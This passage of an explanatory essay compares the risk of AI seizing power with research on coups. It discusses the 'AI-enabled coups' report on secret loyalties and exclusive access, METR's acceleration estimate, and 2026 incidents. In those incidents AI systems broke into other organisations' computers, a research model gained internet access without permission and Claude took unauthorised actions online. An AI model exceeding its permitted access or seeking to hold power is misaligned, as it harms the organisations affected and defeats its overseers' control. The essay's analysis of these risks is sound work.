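The best recent estimate of the pace of AI development at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on a broad index of AI capabilities had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power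 as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, mainly because researchers use it as an assistant.

If that pace continued, AI would advance as much in the two years it took to pass a law as it used to in nearly four. The estimate should be treated with caution because it covers a single company and test scores measure the ability to seize power only indirectly. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

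The defenders would also be getting stronger. Carlsmith expects a world with very capable AI to have much better ways to detect and stop dangerous systems, with AI running some of these defenses. This helps only if people can trust the defending systems, which is least certain just after a similar system has tried to take power.

For this reason, the decline in the risk of another coup over quiet years is a poor guide to AI. Potential plotters in the African countries that Collier and Hoeffler studied did not become far more capable with each quiet year.

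### Who would control the new defences?

The evidence about rulers applies more readily to AI than the evidence about plotters, because people would still be in charge after a repelled AI attempt. Dictators usually take more personal power after defeating a coup. A government that had just defeated an AI system would have good reasons to take control of the most capable models, restrict access to them and monitor computers more closely. These measures might make another AI seizure harder, but they could also make it easier for whoever controlled the models to seize power.

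In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warn that such a takeover could happen even in established democracies.

One argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and either group can refuse. Many coups fail for this reason, as in Senegal in 1962 and Spain in 1981. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

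Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

After a defeated AI seizure of power, frightened people might welcome AI systems that obeyed a single chain of command, and officials could justify exclusive access to those systems as a security measure. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties.

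The remedies in the report all spread power or make it easier to check. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several groups. They want governments to increase oversight of the leading projects and buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

Using AI from several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, the practice of keeping rival army units to check one another, which seems to make coups less likely to succeed but no rarer. The comparison fails if the suppliers' systems share a fault. Rival army units have different commanders and interests, but companies that train AI in similar ways might produce systems that misbehave in the same circumstances.

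Spreading power also has a drawback. Carlsmith argues that having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will be reckless. A single, tightly controlled project would reduce that danger but increase the one that worries Davidson and colleagues.

Suppose that with many developers there is a 20% chance that AI seizes power and a 2% chance that a small group uses AI to take over. The chance of at least one of these is about 22%. If a single project halved the first risk to 10% but raised the second to 15%, the total would rise to about 24%, leaving the society slightly worse off.

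The two risks may also reinforce each other. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it. This would make it easy for the AI to keep the power itself. There is a human precedent in Niger, where the presidential guard defeated one coup and later staged another.

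### How long did defensive measures last in 2026?

In 2026 several AI companies found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the known cases happened during tests of the systems' hacking ability, and the published accounts describe no attempt to seize control of a society. The cases still show how companies behave after a scare and how long their precautions last.

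KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main break-ins by AI systems. In July OpenAI announced that its systems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models in August, and Google disclosed three in September.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September one of its research models gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models.

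The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access, sent teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed the flaws they found. The August measures had failed to prevent another incident within weeks. The September pause was short, but the changes made during it could last much longer.

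Outsiders can't easily tell whether those changes work. On 22 October METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, said that a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Researchers who study failed coups have a similar problem, because their main source is often the government that survived.

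Anthropic also paused some training around the end of August after its systems took unauthorised actions online (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

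In October, documents for Anthropic's stock market listing revealed a further delay. The company had held back the first stage of training for a new model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors in the documents that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. This is the commercial pressure that Carlsmith expected to wear down people's caution.

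The best evidence for the hopeful view came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company was still adding precautions two months after the latest incident on KTVU's list.

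Some newer measures are also meant to outlast a single pause. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that by November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities.

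But Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He says self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants a law that would bar developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.

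Not everyone thinks these measures are adequate or necessary. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

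It is too early to say whether the measures since October have worked, because companies often discover or disclose incidents long after they happen. Google's break-ins took place in May, but it reported them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. By late October OpenAI was still reviewing its systems' past activity and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. With a delay like Google's, break-ins in October or November might not become public until early 2027.
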